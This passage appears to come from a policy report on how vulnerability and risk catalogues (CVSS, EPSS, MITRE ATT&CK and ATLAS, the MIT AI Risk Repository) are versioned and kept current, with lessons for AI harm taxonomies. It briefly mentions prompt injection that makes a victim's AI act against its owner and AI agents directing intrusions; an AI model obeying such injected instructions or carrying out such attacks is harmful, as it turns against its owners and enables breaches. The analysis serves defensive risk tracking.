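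Comparing scores from different CVSS versions can lead to bad decisions. INCIBE's *CVSS V4.0*, from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, gives the example of CVE-2022-32223, which scores 7.3 in version 3.1 and 5.4 in version 4.0. A company that fixes everything above 7.0 would fix this flaw under version 3.1 but might leave it under version 4.0. GitLab planned to use the version 4.0 score where one exists, then version 3, then version 2. This is sensible for a single flaw, but a list sorted by those scores would mix three scales. A company's average score may also fall after such a change without its software becoming any safer.

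Analysts using the same version of CVSS also disagree. *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for VulDB as of 12/29/2022* (NVD, 2022) compares the NVD's ratings with those of VulDB, another vulnerability database. VulDB rated the Attack Complexity of CVE-2020-36617 as High, but the NVD's analyst rated it Low because they found that the attack required no race condition, secret or intercepted traffic. A record should therefore state who scored it and which version they used.

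Such second opinions will become rarer. In April 2026 NIST announced that the NVD would no longer add details to every published flaw. The NVD will not routinely provide its own severity score if the organisation that registered the flaw has supplied one, and it will reanalyse an edited record only if the edit materially affects those details (The Hacker News, 2026). Base values aren't supposed to change, so leaving them alone is reasonable in principle, but errors in the original values are now more likely to go uncorrected.

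### What AI does to each metric

AI can make a recorded value a worse guide to danger even when the value is still correct. The table applies FIRST's definitions to an attacker who has a capable model.

| Metric | Does the correct value change? | What may go stale |
|---|---|---|
| Attack Vector | No. A model doesn't put a distant attacker within reach of a device | Little |
| Attack Complexity | No. The attacker still has to get around the defence | How much a High rating lowers the score |
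| Attack Requirements | No. The race still has to happen | Little, since ordinary software could already repeat an attempt |
| Privileges Required | No. FIRST leaves out how the attacker got the account | How much the requirement lowers the score, if stealing passwords gets easier |
| User Interaction | No. The victim still has to act | How much the requirement lowers the score, if AI-written messages persuade more people |
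| Exploit Maturity | Yes, when an exploit or attack becomes known | An old "Unreported" |
| Automatable | Possibly, from No to Yes | An old "No" |

Attack Complexity is the metric that most clearly depends on human effort. FIRST describes it as the "exploit engineering complexity" of getting past defences, and models have become much better at that engineering. Security MEA's *AI‑Found Zero‑Days Surge, Forcing Security Model Rethink* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos produced 181 working exploits for flaws in the Firefox browser, while the previous best model produced two under the same conditions. The difference is too large to dismiss, although the test was Anthropic's own and covered only one program.

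The ratings of High would still be correct after such an advance because the defences would still be there, but the experts' judgement of how much those defences reduce severity might no longer be accurate. FIRST could correct that judgement by repeating the expert comparisons and releasing a new version, without editing hundreds of thousands of Base records. The case is weaker for Privileges Required and User Interaction because it rests on reasoning about what AI makes easier rather than on measurement.

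Automatable has a different problem, which is that an old "No" could easily stay in place for years. A "No" means that attackers can't reliably automate at least one of four steps: finding targets, preparing the exploit, delivering it and running it. If the reason was that each target needs individual attention, an AI agent may now be able to provide it. But the metric is optional and doesn't affect the score, so makers have little reason to recheck it.

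### Whether Exploit Maturity keeps up

FIRST recommends updating Exploit Maturity as often as possible, preferably automatically, but it leaves the timetable to each organisation. FIRST's chief executive, Chris Gibson, said in Infosecurity Magazine's *FIRST CEO Calls for Global CVE Collaboration amid AI Vulnerability Tsunami* (2026) that the mean time to exploit a flaw had fallen from days, weeks or months to hours.

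VulnCheck, a security company that tracks exploited flaws, found much slower exploitation. Its *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) reports that the median time from a flaw's publication to known exploitation was 80 days in the first half of 2026, down from 120 days in 2025. Gibson was citing a website that tracks zero-days, which attackers use before a fix exists, so they are the fastest cases almost by definition. VulnCheck's median also covers flaws that attackers start using long after publication. Both figures point to faster attacks, but "hours" is a poor description of the typical exploited flaw.

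The number of exploited flaws hasn't grown as quickly as the number of published ones. VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (2026) counted 495 flaws with first evidence of exploitation in the first half of 2026, equal to 1.4% of the flaws published, compared with 1.9% a year earlier. Attackers had used only 14 of 1,061 flaws found with AI tools. These counts leave out unnoticed attacks and stop in June 2026, so they can't rule out a later surge.

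For flaws like VulnCheck's median case, a daily or even weekly update would be fast enough. But 23.43% of the exploited flaws were already being exploited on or before the day of publication (down from 28.93% in 2025), too early for any update schedule to help. FIRST's default protects users here because it assumes the worst when Exploit Maturity is left blank, though an organisation may then patch some flaws sooner than necessary. If the organisation instead records "Unreported" and forgets to update it, a flaw that would score 5.4 by default can stay at 2.0 while criminals share a working exploit. The sensible remedy is to let "Unreported" expire after a few days unless the organisation's data feed confirms it, although FIRST doesn't require this.

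Deciding what counts as an exploit is harder. "Attacked" applies when someone has reported an attack, or when tools that simplify attacks, such as exploit toolkits, are available publicly or privately. FIRST's 2023 definition doesn't settle whether a general-purpose model that can write the exploit in an afternoon counts as such a tool. If it does, a large share of flaws might become "Attacked", and the metric would no longer help anyone set priorities. If it doesn't, "Unreported" may describe a flaw that anyone with access to the model can exploit the same day.

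AI can also make the value too high. VulnCheck (2026) tracked more than 14,400 exploits for flaws catalogued in 2025 and attributed much of that year's growth to AI-generated proof-of-concept code, some of which was misleading or didn't work. A script that searches for published code could change a flaw from "Unreported" to "Proof-of-Concept" and raise its score even if nobody has a working exploit.

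### Companions that change daily

The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), also hosted by FIRST, estimates the chance that attackers will exploit a flaw in the next 30 days. In an example from GitHub (2024), a flaw scores 90.534% and ranks at the 95th percentile, so 95% of other flaws are less likely to be exploited.

The makers of EPSS change both the scores and the model behind them. According to Empirical Security's *Introducing EPSS v4*, the first version used 16 variables so that it could run in a spreadsheet, and daily scores began in January 2021. The second version, in March 2022, was a machine-learning model with more than 1,000 variables. Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here* announced the fifth version for 15 June 2026. It covers more than 318,000 flaws and is better at recognising published exploit code that signals a higher risk. It scored 0.633 on a measure where random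 guessing scores about 0.025 and a perfect model scores 1. The fourth version scored 0.514 on the same data. Empirical Security helps build EPSS and sells services based on it, so an outside test would be useful.

A flaw's EPSS score could therefore have jumped on 15 June because the model changed, even if attackers were doing nothing different. Anyone tracking a trend needs to know which model version produced each score and when it was calculated. Empirical Security includes both in the data it supplies to paying customers, according to its *EPSS Models*.

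CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities Catalog is a simpler list of flaws that attackers are known to have used. FIRST recommends it as a free source for setting Exploit Maturity. The list is hard to dispute because it records events instead of forecasts, but a flaw can't appear on it until somebody has noticed an attack. The NVD also uses it to set priorities, and when NIST moved its backlog of older unprocessed flaws to "Not Scheduled", it exempted those on CISA's list.

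EPSS and CISA's list matter more as AI tools find more flaws. Empirical Security points out that fixing everything with a CVSS score of 7.0 or higher can mean acting on more than half of all published flaws. The CVE Program's *CVE AI Conference Meeting Notes* (2026) record participants arguing in July that, as the volume grows, decisions about what to fix should depend more on whether attackers can exploit a flaw and whether an organisation is exposed to it. But neither EPSS nor CISA's list shows how skilled an attacker must be, so they can't supply an attacker threshold.

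### What a harm taxonomy can borrow

The separation itself carries over well to harm taxonomies. In the network-intrusion entry, the definition (copying files out of a medium-sized company's network) and the damage it does can stay fixed for years. The routes, the tools they require, their prices and their success rates belong in a second group that somebody checks far more often. The two groups can have different maintainers, as in CVSS, where a product's maker supplies the lasting values and its users supply the changing ones.

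Harm taxonomies can also use version labels as CVSS does, and these take almost no effort to add. A skill value of "P2" should include the scale and edition it comes from, because a later edition may move the boundary between P2 and P3. A vector string is also a compact way to publish the separate values behind an overall rating. Common Criteria evaluators report such values too.

FIRST can keep CVSS Base scores constant because it assumes an attacker who already knows everything relevant and ignores how much skill the attack takes. A harm taxonomy with attacker thresholds can't make the same assumptions, because it has to record that skill, as Common Criteria does when it rates attack potential. Almost everything about the attacker therefore belongs in the group of changing facts, which will be much larger than CVSS's single Threat metric.

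The worst-case default also needs to change. For software, assuming the worst leads to some unnecessary patching, but in a harm taxonomy it would change every skill value that nobody had rechecked to "novice". An expired value should instead stay visible, marked as overdue for a check.

Daily forecasts will be possible for only a few kinds of harm. EPSS can learn from hundreds of newly exploited flaws every six months, and fraud or ransomware might provide enough cases for something similar. Biological attacks are far too rare, so those entries will still depend on trials and expert judgement, which take months.

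## How MITRE's catalogue of attack techniques changes without losing its record

FIRST has changed the metrics in CVSS only a few times. The maintainers of a harm taxonomy also have to add, split and retire whole entries while people still rely on the old ones, and MITRE has done this with ATT&CK for more than a decade. *MITRE ATT&CK* (Strom, Applebaum and colleagues, 2018) lists 96 techniques under nine tactics in the first public version, from May 2015. In the version MITRE published in October 2026, the Enterprise part, which covers company networks and cloud services, has 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques under 15 tactics. Mobile phones and industrial control systems have their own parts.

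### What goes into the catalogue

ATT&CK's sub-techniques are more specific than its tactics and techniques. In an example from MITRE, the tactic is getting credentials, the technique is dumping them from a computer that stores them, and the sub-technique is taking them from a Windows store called LSA Secrets. A procedure is what a particular attacker did, including which tool they ran.

ATT&CK also has entries for groups of attackers, the software they use and their campaigns, which are sets of related intrusions over a limited period. MITRE links these entries to techniques, so a security team can look up a technique to see who has used it, or a group to see which techniques to prepare for.

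MITRE adds a technique only when real attackers have used it. Its *Contribute* page rules out hypothetical techniques, laboratory demonstrations and anything that only red teams have done. Its FAQ is a little looser, saying that the team also draws on published research into new techniques close to what attackers already do, because attackers often adopt them quickly. Anyone who proposes a new entry must still supply evidence of real use.

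This rule makes entries easy to check. For example, MITRE's *Query Public AI Services* (2026), an entry about attackers using chatbots for research, names two groups that have done this and gives a reference for each example. One group searched for official email addresses, and the other searched for think tanks and experts to target.

The rule also makes ATT&CK slow to include new attacks. Somebody has to notice an attack and publish a report on it, MITRE has to write the entry, and users then wait for the next release. An attack that nobody reports is never added. According to AI Era's *Mexican Government Multi-Agency AI-Assisted Breach (Gambit Security, Feb 2026)*, one person used two commercial AI products to break into nine Mexican government agencies between late December 2025 and mid-February 2026. The company Gambit Security disclosed the breach in late February. MITRE published a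 release two months later, but the breach first appears in the one after that. MITRE's *Updates* (2026) dates that release to 13 October, about seven and a half months after the disclosure.

### Four version numbers

MITRE's *Version History* explains how MITRE numbers the catalogue as a whole. The first part of the number goes up with each content release, which since 2021 has come every April and October. The second part goes up with small releases in between, which correct typos and data but don't usually add anything new. MITRE keeps every release since version 3 online, so a reader of an old report can look up an entry as it was when the report was written.

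Since October 2018, every technique, group and piece of software has also had its own MAJOR.MINOR version number, starting at 1.0 (MITRE, *Updates*, 2018). Two more numbers identify the format of the data (MITRE, *ATT&CK Versioning*).

| Number | Example | Who changes it | What a change means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catalogue release | v20.1 | MITRE | New content (first part) or corrections (second part) |
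| Object version | 1.2 | MITRE | Someone has meaningfully updated this entry |
| ATT&CK specification | 3.3.0 | MITRE | Entries have different fields, or there are new kinds of entry |
| STIX version | 2.1 | OASIS | The general format for exchanging threat data has changed |

ATT&CK records have separate version numbers for format and content, which prevents readers from mistaking a technical edit for a fresh check, as they could with CAPEC's dates. In a comparison of ATT&CK v18 with v19 by the Center for Threat-Informed Defense, one campaign's modification date changed from October 2024 to April 2026, and its specification number went from 3.2.0 to 3.3.0. Its object version stayed the same, so an analyst can tell that only the format changed. A hacking group's record in the center's data had the same specification change, but its object version also went from 5.2 to 5.3, so it is worth rereading.

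The drawback is that developers have to keep track of several version numbers and nobody can easily test every combination, as MITRE's *Versioning Philosophy*, a draft guide for programmers, acknowledges. A harm taxonomy with a few dozen entries probably needs only a release number, a number for each entry and a number for the format.

### What counts as a major change

Under the 2018 rules, MITRE raises a technique's major version number when it renames the technique or broadens or narrows its definition. It raises the minor number for new examples, better descriptions and changes to metadata, such as the platforms a technique works on or the permissions involved. MITRE now also has a category for patches, which don't change the version number. *Query Public AI Services* is still at version 1.0, although MITRE edited it on 12 May 2026, seven weeks after creating it.

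A harm taxonomy shouldn't copy the rule that metadata changes are minor. This scheme classes an attack's requirements as metadata, so a fall in the required skill from "expert" to "novice" would count as a minor change, just like an added reference. Users who watch only for major changes would miss it. MITRE's draft guide suits a harm taxonomy better because it reserves major version numbers for changes that affect how analysts interpret an entry, and it includes revised metadata among them. However, the older rules are easier to apply consistently. Maintainers could avoid the problem by stating that any change to an attacker threshold is major.

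Each release comes with two lists of changes, one for people to read and one in JSON for software. The lists include changes to single fields. MITRE's *ATT&CK Changes Between v16.0 and v16.1* lists one technique whose only changes are a new modification date and the word "Retrieved" added to a reference. Software can filter out such minor edits and alert a company only when an entry it relies on has changed in substance. An AI developer could do the same with the entries behind its safety tests.

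### Retiring an entry

MITRE's *Updates* (2026) for April defines three terms for removed entries. A revoked entry has a replacement, which MITRE names. A deprecated entry is no longer in use and has no replacement. A deleted entry is gone from the data, so an analyst who finds its identifier in an old report can't look it up in the current release.

Version 19 contains nine clear examples of revocation in the part for industrial control systems, where MITRE was introducing sub-techniques. For example, MITRE revoked two separate techniques, "Default Credentials" and "Hardcoded Credentials", and linked each to a sub-technique of a new entry, "Insecure Credentials". Anyone with old records can update them by following the links, without having to make any judgments.

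Identifiers need similar care when only their format changes. In 2018 MITRE gave all techniques the same style of number and redirected links with the old numbers to the right pages. The redirects didn't update charts of techniques that users had saved, so those users had to replace the old numbers themselves.

MITRE retires fields in two stages, which gives users time to adapt. Its *STIX Schema Changelog* records that MITRE stopped supporting seven fields in technique entries in October 2025 and will remove them in the next major version of the specification. They include the permissions an attacker needs and the system requirements. PRE-ATT&CK's difficulty ratings were already gone, and these were among the last fields that recorded what an attacker needs to use a technique, so ATT&CK is moving further from anything like an attacker threshold.

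Retired entries sometimes come back. "Abuse Accessibility Features" covers malicious phone apps that misuse functions meant for disabled people, such as reading the screen aloud. MITRE deprecated it in version 7, in 2020, according to Cybersecurity Help's *MITRE releases ATT&CK V18 with major updates*. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) announced its return in version 18, more than five years later. Another entry, "Deliver Malicious Application via Other Means", returned in October 2026 after last appearing in version 11, in 2022.

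These cases show that a maintainer can't know at the time which retirements will last. Two cases in a catalogue of this size are too few to show that retirement is often a mistake, and the release notes don't give MITRE's reasons. Keeping a deprecated entry takes almost no work, but a maintainer who deletes one and later needs it has to rewrite it and work out which old records referred to it. Attacker thresholds are another reason to keep old entries, because a developer can withdraw the model that made an attack easy and a later model can make it easy again.

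### The split of Defense Evasion

The largest recent change to ATT&CK was to Defense Evasion (TA0005), a tactic that covered everything attackers do to avoid being caught. Y-Security's copy of the old entry, *TA0005 Defense Evasion*, lists 47 techniques. Initial Access, which covers ways of getting into a network, has only 11 in the current version.

Besides being too large, the "Defense Evasion" category combined two kinds of technique. Some of its 47 techniques hide an attack from security software that is still running, for example by making a malicious file look like an ordinary one. Others switch the software off or delete its logs. According to Hermes Codex, a security blog, a company has to test separately whether it can detect hidden attacks and whether its tools survive tampering. Managers couldn't tell from a report that put both under "Defense Evasion" which kind of defense needed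 money.

In version 19, on 28 April 2026, MITRE replaced the tactic with two: Stealth, which covers hiding and kept the identifier TA0005, and Defense Impairment, which covers sabotage and got a new identifier, TA0112. Positive Technologies' *MITRE has released the scheduled ATT&CK Matrix v19 update* (2026) says that the attacker's intent separates the two and reports that some techniques fell under both. The overlap seems to have been small or short-lived. In the copy of version 20 in Rees's *Interactive MITRE ATT&CK Matrix*, Stealth has 31 techniques, Defense Impairment has 18, and no technique is in both.

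MITRE gave users about six months' warning by presenting the plan at its conference, as D3 Security's *MITRE ATT&CK is Deprecating a Tactic* reported, and published its reasons in March. It had planned to call the second tactic "Impair Defenses" but changed the name, so people who prepared early had to correct it.

The release came with a crosswalk, a table that maps entries in the old version to entries in the new one. The table below shows how the main changes work. It draws on *Remap detection rules to MITRE ATT&CK v19*, a migration guide from the security software company Elastic, and uses the current names.

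| Before version 19 | Now | Can software convert old records? |
|---|---|---|
| Impair Defenses (T1562) and two of its sub-techniques (T1562.001 and T1562.006) | Disable or Modify Tools (T1685) | Yes |
| The other sub-techniques of T1562 | New identifiers under Defense Impairment | Yes |
| Exploitation for Defense Evasion (T1211) | Exploitation for Stealth (T1211) or Exploitation for Defense Impairment (T1687) | No, someone has to choose |
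| Defense Evasion (TA0005), with no technique recorded | Stealth (TA0005), Defense Impairment (TA0112) or, in a few cases, another tactic | No, someone has to choose |

When several old entries merge into one, software can convert the old records but can't convert them back, because nothing in "T1685" shows which of the three old identifiers a record used. The original value should therefore stay in the record next to the new one. When one entry splits into two, a person has to review each record. They can usually look up the new tactic if the record names the technique, but they have to go back to the evidence if it names only "Defense Evasion".

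Companies had to do this for their detection rules, which are stored searches that raise an alert about suspicious activity. Elastic updated the rules it supplies. Customers had to find and edit the rules they had written themselves, along with any dashboards and reports that used the old identifiers. Elastic's software marks the outdated ones and no longer lets anyone choose a tactic from version 18 or earlier when editing a rule.

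Researchers have the same problem. Guru and colleagues published their analysis of accounts banned by Anthropic on 3 June 2026, five weeks after version 19 came out, but they had coded the accounts in version 18. Anyone who wants to compare a newer set of accounts with theirs, tactic by tactic, first has to convert one set to the version used for the other.

### The cost of reusing TA0005

The identifier TA0005 still works but now has a narrower meaning, which is easier to miss than an identifier that stops working. Hive Security (2026) warned just before the release that existing rules wouldn't break but would describe less than they used to.

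Suppose a company gets 100 alerts a month under TA0005, 60 for hiding and 40 for sabotage (the numbers are invented). In May it remaps its rules. The dashboard now shows 60 alerts under TA0005, and a manager might conclude from the drop that a new security product is working. D3 Security's *MITRE ATT&CK v19 Drops April 28* (2026) points out that no attacker behaved differently that day.

Remapping the rules doesn't correct old alerts, because each alert in Elastic's software keeps the tactic assigned when it was raised. A search for TA0005 therefore returns old alerts for both hiding and sabotage, mixed with new ones for hiding only. Elastic suggests searching for TA0005 and TA0112 together, which brings the total in the example back to 100 but can't separate hiding from sabotage in alerts from before May. Each alert also stores the tactic's name, so an analyst can tell "Defense Evasion"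 from "Stealth" even though both are TA0005.

Reusing the old identifier keeps it correct for every rule about hiding, and those rules are probably the majority because Stealth is the larger of the two tactics. That may be worth some confusion for a security team that edits its rules all the time. Reuse is a bad choice for a harm taxonomy, whose identifiers may end up in a company policy or a contract that nobody rereads for years. If the maintainers split "network intrusion" into intrusions that people direct and intrusions that an AI agent directs, and the first half keeps the old number, every document that cites the number will silently stop covering agents. The maintainers should give both halves new numbers, mark the old number as revoked, and name the new ones as its replacements.

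Counts are just as easy to misread after a reorganisation. When MITRE (2020) introduced sub-techniques in version 7, the number of Enterprise techniques fell from 266 to 156, with 272 sub-techniques beneath them. A company that could detect 133 techniques, half of the old list, would have needed the crosswalk to work out what share of the new list it covered. MITRE had published most of version 7 as a trial release about three months earlier, and it documented what it changed between the trial and the final release. A trial release is a sensible way to find mistakes before thousands of users convert their records.

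### How ATT&CK covers attackers' use of AI

ATT&CK has had an entry for attackers who obtain AI tools since before version 19. Positive Technologies' copy of the entry, *T1588.007*, mentions research on targets, simple scripts, deceptive messages and malicious code. MITRE added *Query Public AI Services* in 2026. Both entries describe how attackers prepare. MITRE notes that targets can't see most of the chatbot activity and that ordinary preventive controls don't help, so it advises defenders to look for the attack's later stages instead.

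Neither entry describes an agent that runs the attack, which is the gap Anthropic's study had found. The August 2026 release, v19.2, didn't fill it. MITRE's *August 2026 Enterprise Updates* (2026) lists patches to six techniques in the Enterprise part and no additions.

Version 20 went further in October, adding techniques that MITRE describes as "AI-focused and AI-enabled." Rees lists two kinds of prompt injection among them, in which an attacker gives a victim's AI system instructions that make it act against its owner. These are attacks on AI, so they don't show how to record attacks by AI. The closest announced change is a campaign entry for the Mexican breach, which MITRE calls AI-assisted. Analysts can cite this entry as a dated case, but it describes a single operation, so they can't use it to label the next intrusion in which an agent chooses the steps. MITRE announced no technique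 for labeling such intrusions.

MITRE may have a good reason, since a technique in ATT&CK is something a defender might detect or prevent, and a remote login looks much the same whether a person or an agent makes it. THE Journal's *Studies Suggest AI Is Accelerating Familiar Cyber Attacks* (2026), which covers research from the Black Hat security conference in August 2026, reports that AI was making attacks faster and larger without replacing the methods that defenders already face. If so, the list of methods is still right. But a harm taxonomy also needs to record whether a person or an agent directs an attack, because that determines how many people are able to carry it out. Defenders also have less time to respond when no human has to decide on the next step.

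Version 20 is already behind events. On 30 October, 17 days after that version's release, Google's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026) described intrusions at machine speed by attackers using ARTEX and similar frameworks, which let AI agents carry out the kind of break-in that security testers perform. If MITRE keeps to its usual timetable, the next release that could add a technique for this is due in April 2027.

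MITRE also runs ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems. Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, explain that traditional security models don't fully capture the ways into such systems. Entries in MITRE's ATLAS data file give the matching ATT&CK identifier where there is one, so the two catalogues can develop separately and stay linked. ATLAS entries can also have a label for how well attested the technique is. insidejob's copy of the *Obtain Capabilities* entry has the label "Realized", which means someone has observed the technique in real attacks.

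### Who advises MITRE

MITRE decides what goes into ATT&CK. SecurityWeek reported that in October 2025, along with version 18, MITRE announced an Advisory Council to give users a formal way to be heard. MITRE (2026) named the twelve members on 25 February 2026. Two work for MITRE, and the others come from security companies such as CrowdStrike and Huntress, from Microsoft and Google, from a bank and a hospital operator, from Purdue University and from the US cybersecurity agency CISA. They advise on strategy, content, methods and quality standards.

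MITRE calls the council independent, but the council has no authority over ATT&CK, and MITRE only promises to consider its recommendations. This is reasonable for a catalogue with a competent owner, and it brings in people who have to adapt to every reorganisation. Those people may prefer stability, so a harm taxonomy would also need some members with an interest in change, such as evaluators who test new models and would be the first to know that an entry is wrong. MITRE's list includes Google and Microsoft, which both build models, but nobody on it represents an AI developer's model-testing team.

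### What to copy, and where waiting fails

Almost all of MITRE's record-keeping would work for a harm taxonomy, and a small team could do it in a spreadsheet. Each entry needs a permanent identifier, a version number, a status (current, deprecated or revoked) and the names of any replacements. Each release needs a machine-readable list of changes, and old releases should stay online. The taxonomy would also need a separate date for when each entry was last checked, which MITRE's records lack.

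MITRE's rule of recording only observed behaviour is acceptable for most hacking, because companies suffer thousands of intrusions, each does limited damage, and the first few victims of a new technique provide the evidence that protects the rest. For a biological weapon, the first observed case might be a catastrophe. Only researchers had made the redesigned proteins that got past DNA screening software, and only on computers, so the rule would have kept that weakness off the list until an attacker used it.

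A harm taxonomy should therefore accept trials and realistic tests as grounds for adding an entry, as well as for lowering a threshold. Each entry's evidence field can serve the same purpose as ATLAS's label, so readers who want ATT&CK's standard of proof can filter for real incidents.

MITRE's rule keeps out much speculation, so a taxonomy that drops it needs another limit. Otherwise, maintainers could fill the list with attacks that someone has only imagined, and evaluators would waste time on them. Requiring evidence that people or models can complete an attack's hardest step would exclude most of these. Public entries for untried attacks may also have to leave out the method, since a detailed description could help the first person to try one.

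The six-month cycle suits changes to the structure, because every split or merger makes work for users. It is too slow for attacker thresholds, because a model that comes out a week after a release could leave an entry wrong for almost half a year. MITRE already publishes small releases between cycles to make corrections. A harm taxonomy could use similar releases to change a threshold within days, and save new categories for April and October.

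## How AI risk repositories are updated

Maintainers at MIT and the University of Queensland build the MIT AI Risk Repository by copying risks from published lists and sorting them. New versions mostly add more lists. This keeps a good record of what experts have worried about, but it leaves old assumptions about attackers in place. MITRE, by contrast, writes the entries in ATT&CK itself, so it can rewrite them when attacks change.

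### How a risk gets into the MIT repository

For *The AI Risk Repository* (2024, last revised in March 2026), Slattery, Saeri and colleagues searched for documents that propose a broad classification of AI risks and found 17,288 records. Software ranked these by likely relevance, the team screened 7,945 of them, and the first version included 43 documents.

For each document, a researcher fills in a spreadsheet with the title, authors and year, the name and description of every risk, and the page number. The researchers keep the source's wording and try not to guess what its authors meant. They then sort each risk in two ways. The causal taxonomy records how the risk arises:

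| Field | What it records | Options |
|---|---|---|
| Entity | Whose decision or action causes the risk | Human, AI, Other |
| Intent | Whether the harm is an expected result of pursuing a goal | Intentional, Unintentional, Other |
| Timing | Whether it happens before or after people start using the system | Pre-deployment, Post-deployment, Other |

"Other" covers risks that fit both main options or have an unclear source. The domain taxonomy sorts risks by kind of harm into seven domains: discrimination and toxicity, privacy and security, misinformation, malicious actors and misuse, human-computer interaction, socioeconomic and environmental harm, and AI system failures. These divide into 24 subdomains, and each risk goes into the one that fits best.

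None of these fields records an attacker's skill or resources, or how likely the harm is. Entity comes closest, but a teenager and an intelligence service both count as "Human". Entity does let coders record that an AI system acted, which ATT&CK does not. It would still fit the GTG-1002 espionage campaign poorly, because people chose the targets and Claude did much of the hacking. A coder would have to pick one of the three options, and none shows how much the people delegated.

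Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that they could not capture the likelihood or severity of risks. A reviewer suggested both while the team was developing the causal taxonomy, and the team left them for future work. The MIT AI Risk Initiative has since published experts' views on which risks will cause the most severe harm, but as a separate dataset.

The rules for choosing documents also exclude much of what is known about attackers. The team leaves out lists that cover a single category of risk and documents about how to assess risks. This is sensible for a broad collection, but those documents tend to have the most detailed descriptions of attackers, as in RAND's study of who could steal an AI model. So even if the spreadsheet had a column for skill, many of its cells would be empty.

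### Four versions

The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Update* (2025) gives the history up to Version 4. (The exact totals for Versions 1 and 4 come from the paper.)

| Version | Date | Documents | Risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | August 2024 | 43 | 777 |
| 2 | December 2024 | 56 | Over 1,000 |
| 3 | April 2025 | 65 | Over 1,600 |
| 4 | December 2025 | 74 | 1,725 |

According to the announcement, the three updates added about 300, 600 and 200 risks. Together with the original 777, that makes almost 1,900, about 150 more than the actual total. The maintainers may have rounded the numbers up or removed some risks. The announcement lists the new documents but no changed or deleted risks, so readers can't tell which. In November 2026, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's "About Us" page still gave the April 2025 totals.

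In *Repository Updates* (2024), the MIT AI Risk Initiative said it intended to publish an update every quarter in 2025, including changes to risk definitions. It also hoped to make a major revision that could add or remove categories. It published only two updates that year, and its 2026 paper describes reviews twice a year.

The MIT AI Risk Initiative does not seem to have released a fifth version. The guide to its website, as of August 2026, lists the December 2025 update as the latest. The team has been working on other projects. *Introducing the AI Risk Navigator* (Michaels, Saeri and Slattery, 2026) presents a tool for exploring the initiative's datasets together, and the initiative's *AI Risk Mitigations* page describes a separate collection of more than 2,200 ways to reduce risks.

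People recommended 44 documents for the repository between May 2024 and March 2025, and the team accepted 22. Over the next nine months, people recommended 78 and the team accepted 9. A gap of eight months between versions does little damage to an archive of published lists, but it would be a serious problem if the repository recorded what attackers can do with current models.

The biggest change to the categories was a new subdomain for multi-agent risks, added in April 2025. It covers AI systems that fail to coordinate, compete in harmful ways or collude. Only five of the 74 documents include risks in this subdomain, and all five joined the repository in April 2025 or later. Perhaps none of the 56 earlier documents mentioned these risks, or perhaps the team didn't recheck them. The paper explains how the team codes new documents but doesn't mention recoding old ones. The distinction matters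 because Slattery and colleagues present the low figure (7% of documents) as a sign that the field has neglected multi-agent risks.

The subdomain numbers aren't stable either. In the paper, 4.2 is cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm, and 4.3 is fraud. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's public page, *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, reverses them. If a developer commits in its policy to testing for "4.2", it could mean either one, so citations should give a subdomain's name as well as its number.

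### A 2022 prediction next to 2025 incidents

One of the repository's original 43 documents is a 2022 taxonomy by Weidinger and colleagues at DeepMind. It includes a risk called "Assisting code generation for cyber security threats", which they labelled "Anticipated" to separate it from risks already observed. Under the repository's definitions, this is a risk that humans cause intentionally after deployment, and it belongs in the subdomain for cyberattacks and weapons.

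Version 4 added a 2025 taxonomy that Li and colleagues based on 499 reported AI incidents. That taxonomy also includes risks in the cyberattack subdomain, so the repository lists a prediction from 2022 and a category drawn from real events as the same kind of risk. Slattery and colleagues list no column for the "Anticipated" label or for later evidence. By 2026, Anthropic had banned hundreds of accounts for using Claude to develop malware, so "anticipated" is no longer accurate.

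The 2022 entry is still accurate as a quotation, but it is out of date as a description of the present. A careful reader can find the year and page number and look up the original. The year alone is a poor guide to whether an entry is outdated, though, because much of what was written in 2022 about biased hiring software is still true, and the repository doesn't separate risks that depend on the state of technology from those that don't.

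The maintainers' summaries also contain assumptions about attackers. In describing the cyberattack subdomain, the maintainers write that "even those with limited coding and technical experience" could use AI to produce malware, citing two sources from 2023 and 2024. The claim resembles an attacker threshold, but it has no date, model or success rate, so nobody can tell what result would confirm or overturn it.

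The repository also keeps old editions of documents after adding newer ones. Version 1 included version 0.5 of a safety benchmark from MLCommons, an industry consortium, and Version 3 added version 1.0 of the same benchmark. The repository also includes both the interim International AI Safety Report from 2024 and the full report from 2025, as well as three related taxonomies by Weidinger and colleagues. The maintainers treat each of these as a separate document when they count how many documents mention a given risk. ATT&CK marks a replaced entry as revoked and names the replacement. The MIT team could do the same for replaced documents with very little work.

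### ATLAS, the AI Incident Database and AILuminate

MITRE's ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, handles predictions better by giving each technique a maturity label. "Feasible" means researchers have shown that the technique can work, "Demonstrated" means it has worked in an exercise on a realistic system, and "Realized" means attackers have used it. MITRE releases new versions several times a year, so it can upgrade a label fairly soon after a real attack. If the 2022 malware entry had carried a similar label, that label would have changed long ago.

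The ATLAS label doesn't show who can carry out an attack. A technique counts as "Realized" once a single intelligence service has used it, even if it remains far beyond everyone else's abilities. ATLAS also has case studies that name the attacker or research team where possible. A maintainer could use these as evidence of how capable an attacker must be, but someone would have to judge the attacker's skill separately.

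The AI Incident Database, run by the non-profit Responsible AI Collaborative, keeps the record of an event separate from its classification. Several groups can classify the same incidents, each with its own taxonomy, such as MIT's. The database's front page, *Welcome to the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database*, shows incident numbers as high as 1697.

The MIT AI Risk Initiative uses a language model to read the reports on each incident and rate 13 kinds of harm from negligible to catastrophic. Its *Harm Taxonomy* page lists ten kinds taken from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, and three that the initiative added, including psychological harm. Because software does the rating, the team can apply a new category to every old incident without asking people to reread the reports. Of the methods compared here, this one takes the least work to bring old records up to date.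 The initiative reports that the model agrees with experts about as well as two experts agree with each other, but it still recommends checking any trend before relying on it.

The tracker doesn't classify attackers by skill. It could, but the reports come from volunteers and vary in detail, so many would contain too little information about the attacker. Skill would also be the wrong thing to record for some incidents. In incident 1697, a former California police officer reportedly used a licence-plate reader system to track a woman he was seeing and her other partners. This probably took very little technical skill, but it required access to the system, which his job presumably gave him.

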